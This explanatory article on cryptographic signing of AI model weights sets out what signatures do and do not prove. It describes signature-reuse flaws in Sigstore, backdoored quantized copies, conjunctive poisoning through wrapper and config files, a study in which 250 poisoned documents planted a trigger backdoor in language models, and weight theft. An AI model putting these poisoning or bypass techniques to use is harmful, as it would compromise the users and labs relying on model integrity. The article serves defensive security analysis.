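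Kubernetes can refuse to start a program whose package lacks a valid signature. But companies usually keep a model separate from the program that runs it, and the server downloads the model only after Kubernetes has approved the program. The server can therefore pass every check and then load weights that nobody has verified.

The main exception is a tool that Red Hat donated to the Sigstore project and includes in one of its own products. Administrators label the applications they want to protect, and the tool verifies the model's OMS signature before each one starts. It works on files already in place, so it can't control the download, and it doesn't protect unlabelled applications.

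Kliukovkin has proposed building the signature check into the download step of KServe, a popular program for running models on Kubernetes. The proposal was still under review in July 2026. In its strict mode, a server would not start if the signature were wrong or missing, or if the check crashed. Missing signatures have to count as failures because an attacker who can replace a model can also delete the signature beside it. This is hard to enforce while most public models are unsigned, since a company that required signatures would have to reject those models or review and sign them itself.

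Even strict checking can let through the wrong model, because an attacker could substitute an older version that the same publisher had signed, perhaps one with a known flaw. Kliukovkin therefore wants the check to cover the signer, the model's name and, where possible, its version.

### From one signature to a chain

CoSAI describes three levels of maturity for organisations that sign models. At Level 1, a signature ties a model's files to whoever signed them. At Level 2, signatures also link related models, so that someone using a fine-tuned model can trace it to the signed original. At Level 3, signed records describe the model's training and properties in a form that software can check against an organisation's rules. A company could, for example, automatically block any model trained on a dataset it had banned.

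Nvidia's signatures, as the company describes them, are at Level 1, which is enough for a customer who runs exactly the files Nvidia published. They don't cover the quantized copies that many people run on their own computers, because each of those is a new artifact. Whoever makes a quantized copy can sign it, and at Level 2 that signature would also identify the original model.

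## What a valid signature shows about a model's weights

Suppose a user downloads a signed model and verification succeeds. The hashes match, and the name on the certificate is the one the user expected. To conclude that the weights are safe to use, the user still has to accept three premises:

1. The signature really came from the named signer.
2. The signed files are the ones that will run.
3. Nothing had gone wrong with the model before the signer signed it.

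According to the OMS software's PyPI page, *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, a signature from a trusted identity shows that nobody has tampered with the model "after training". This holds only if the trainer signs the model immediately after training.

### Did the named signer make the signature?

Sigstore limits the damage from a stolen login by issuing certificates that last only ten minutes. In November 2026, the security company Chainguard found a way around that limit. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on December 3, describes how an attacker with one stolen login token could have kept producing valid signatures indefinitely.

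Sigstore accepted a defective kind of public key, for which one fixed signature is valid for every file. An attacker could use a stolen token to get a certificate for such a key, then get a timestamp for the signature before the certificate expired. Months later, the attacker could attach the same signature to a new file, and the old timestamp would still make it look as if the file had been signed while the certificate was valid.

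Chainguard reported the flaw on November 22. The same day, Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for their Go, Rust and Python verification software, which protect only the people who install them. The official advisory became public on December 3.

The OMS software may well have inherited the flaw, because it is built on sigstore-python, one of the verifiers Chainguard names. Anyone who checks Sigstore signatures on models should make sure they have the repaired version of sigstore-python. How exposed they were probably depends on what evidence of the signing time their software accepted, since a log entry refers to a particular artifact and is harder to reuse than a timestamp. OMS signatures made without Sigstore don't rely on its ten-minute certificates, so this flaw should not have affected them.

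Researchers found other mistakes in Sigstore's verification software in 2026. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Sigstore/Cosign/V3 package* (2026) describes one that could cause Cosign, Sigstore's general signing tool, to accept a log entry for a different artifact. OSV's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026) describes another, rated low in severity, that let someone with an expired key make signatures that a Sigstore library would accept.

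None of these flaws involved breaking a sound signature algorithm. Weaknesses in the algorithms would be harder to repair. Zorz (2026), in *AI models found flaws in internet cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed*, reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had found such weaknesses in widely used cryptography, though not in the newer post-quantum standards. The companies' statement of December 5 did not name the algorithms, and nothing so far suggests that Sigstore's are among them.

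If someone signs a model in another person's name, the public log gives the real publisher a chance to discover the fraud. Google (2025) went too far in writing that the log rules out "split-view attacks", in which different users get different versions of a model. A thief with the publisher's account can log a second version, and whoever downloads it will find a valid signature and a matching log entry.

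A valid signature is good evidence of who signed, as long as the signer's account is secure and the user's software is up to date.

### Are the signed files the ones that run?

A lab's signature doesn't cover quantized copies of its model, which often come from someone else. If a hobbyist makes a copy and signs it, the signature shows only who published it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* points out that someone who had put a backdoor in the copy could sign it just as validly. At its second level of maturity, CoSAI recommends a signed record naming the lab's model as the source, but the user would still have to trust the hobbyist that the copy was faithful.

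A more reliable check is to quantize the lab's weights again and see whether the result has the same hash. Software developers already do something similar. In continuous tests of one release of Debian, a version of Linux, they can rebuild over 96 percent of the packages and get exactly the same bytes.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* checked whether the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 disclosed enough for an outsider to rebuild a file bit for bit. Two contained no weights, and none of the other 198 disclosed enough under the study's rules.

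The zero is less bad than it sounds, because the rules required a record of the build environment, such as the compiler and processor type, and the GGUF format has no field for that. Publishers could have put the details on their model cards, but none did. The source weights and any calibration statistics, which the quantizer uses to determine where precision matters most, were available for 148 of the repositories.

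The researchers then tried to rebuild files from four repositories that had disclosed their other inputs. Using only the information in the model cards, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in a popular 4-bit format. After supplying two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on x86 processors, the traditional kind in PCs, and five of eight on arm64, the kind in most phones.

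One of these settings controls rounding. To calculate a × b + c, a processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or only once at the end, and the answers sometimes differ very slightly. A quantized model stores its weights as small whole numbers, in blocks that each have a scale. If the scale is 0.02, the number 7 stands for a weight of about 0.14. A tiny rounding difference can change the scale, which changes the stored bytes even though nobody has tampered with them. The other missing setting was the exact precision used for each part of the model, which mattered for some models.

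Publishers could probably fix this problem. One compiler setting made the results identical on every platform tested and increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.06 percent. But the setting isn't the default in llama.cpp, the software commonly used to make GGUF files. Publishers would also have to share their calibration statistics, because the researchers' recalculated statistics did not match. The method also failed on a file made with an older release of llama.cpp.

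If an exact match is impossible, the user has to judge whether tampering caused the differences. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* found that an attacker could alter up to about 0.2 percent of the weights at random, or 14 million in a model with 7 billion, without standing out from ordinary variation. That share might be higher if the checker had to allow for more kinds of computer. A carefully targeted edit escaped the statistical tests altogether.

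Spot checks don't help much against small edits. If an attacker alters 10 blocks out of a million, someone picking blocks at random would need to check about 259,000 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered block.

Even an exact match can't rule out malicious original weights. Earlier research showed that an attacker can design weights that behave normally until someone quantizes them. An honest quantizer would then produce harmful weights, and everyone who repeated the process would get the same result.

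The weights are also only part of what runs. A chat application usually reads settings from configuration files and has a wrapper, a script that builds the prompt and processes the model's reply. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, from August 2026, tested an attack through these files on fifteen models. The attacker hides a marker in the wrapper and puts matching values in a configuration file. When the wrapper finds both, it changes the model's reply, for example by adding text. The weights stay the same, so a signature covering only the weights would still be valid.

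This version of the attack is probably hard to use against strangers, because someone must supply a secret key when the application runs. Simpler versions that use only one of the files also worked, but they are easier to spot.

An OMS signature over the whole release would expose such changes to a publisher's files. But the publisher has to include the wrapper and configuration files, and the wrapper may belong to a separate application. A signature also wouldn't stop attackers who sign their own releases, as the uploader of the two rigged GGUF models could have done.

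### Were the weights sound when the signer signed them?

An honest publisher can unknowingly sign a compromised model. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed how little poisoned data it might take to compromise one. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

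Models of every size learned to produce gibberish in response to the trigger after training on 250 of these documents, but the attack was unreliable with only 100. The largest model needed no more of them than the smallest, even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much text. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data.

The study is strong evidence that a large dataset does not protect a model by diluting the poisoned documents, but weaker evidence about the most dangerous attacks. The backdoor it tested made models produce gibberish, which is fairly harmless, and the researchers did not know whether the pattern would hold for much larger models or more complex behaviour. Sharif's statement that about 250 documents can compromise a model of any size therefore goes beyond what they tested.

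A lab could unknowingly train a model on documents that plant a backdoor, then sign the weights as soon as training ends. The signature would be valid and users would run exactly the files the lab signed, but the model would still have the backdoor.

Signatures could still help the lab find where the backdoor came from. If the published files contain the backdoor and match the trainer's signature, it was already there when training finished, and investigators can focus on the training process and its inputs. If the files match only the publisher's signature, someone may have altered them in storage between training and release. A signature also makes it harder for a publisher to blame the hub for a model that was faulty from the start.

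Once someone has identified the poisoned data, provenance lets the lab find the other models trained on it. Without it, the lab might have to test every model for a trigger it doesn't know. Chaudhuri and colleagues want the records to include human ratings and test data, so that investigators can also trace the effects of manipulated ratings or tests. Customers could use provenance before anything goes wrong, for instance by refusing models whose makers won't say where their data came from.

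### Tampering and theft

Even if all three premises hold, someone may have stolen a copy of the weights, and the signature on that copy will still be valid. If a lab has published the signed hashes of an unreleased model, a thief could use the hashes to convince a buyer that the stolen weights are genuine.

The research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on the theft of weights, in May 2024, a month after Google's white paper. The report identified 38 ways to attack a lab's systems and set out five security levels, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to withstand the most capable states. RAND recommended that labs keep all copies of the weights on a few closely controlled systems, give fewer people access to the weights, and harden the software through which people use them.

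When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, its measures included limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held its model weights. Weights are such large files that a slow connection gives staff time to notice a theft. The SL5 Task Force has been working out how a lab could reach RAND's highest security level.

Google's white paper deals with tampering and RAND's report with theft, but some measures help with both. Reducing the number of people who can access the weights makes them harder to copy or alter. Rules about what code can run on a company's systems, like those of Google's Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), can also block programs written to do either.

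Within a lab, signing is most useful against an insider who can change stored files but can't sign as the training system. The table is for a lab where the training system signs each model when training ends and the lab's servers verify the signature before loading the model.

| What the insider does | Would verification fail? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites some of the stored weights | Yes | A clean backup from which to restore them |
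| Copies the weights to an outside computer | No | Tighter access and limits on outgoing data |
| Slips poisoned data into an approved training run | No | Controls on data, and provenance for tracing affected models |
| Replaces the model with an older signed version | Only if the server also checks the version | A list of approved versions |
| Removes the verification step from the server's software | No, because it would never run | A second person's approval for code changes |

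The first case matters because ordinary tests might miss a small, deliberate change to the weights.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised both concerns. Over a weekend, the intruder moved through several of the company's internal clusters. Signatures could not have stopped the intruder from reading the internal datasets there, and they can't show whether anyone copied the data.

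Hugging Face said that its own published packages and container images, which bundle software ready to run, had been "verified clean". For public models, datasets and hosted applications, it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. The wording may differ because millions of models made by other people are hard to check. A company can compare its own software with a trusted copy, but it may not have an independent copy of everything its users have uploaded.

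Someone who downloaded a signed model that week could check that its files matched what the publisher had signed, without relying on Hugging Face's investigation. They would need to know the publisher's identity from a source other than the hub. For an unsigned model, they could compare its hashes with those of a copy downloaded before the attack, if someone they trusted had kept one.

What a signature shows also depends on who controls the signing. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. A thief with a publisher's token might be able to upload an altered model, but couldn't sign it as the publisher if signing required a separate Google or GitHub account. Automatic signing by the hub, as in Kaggle's design, would not give that protection.

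Signatures would have done little to keep the intruder out. The attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the way Hugging Face processed uploads. If the intruder had signed the dataset, the signature would have been valid, and Hugging Face's servers could still have run the malicious code.
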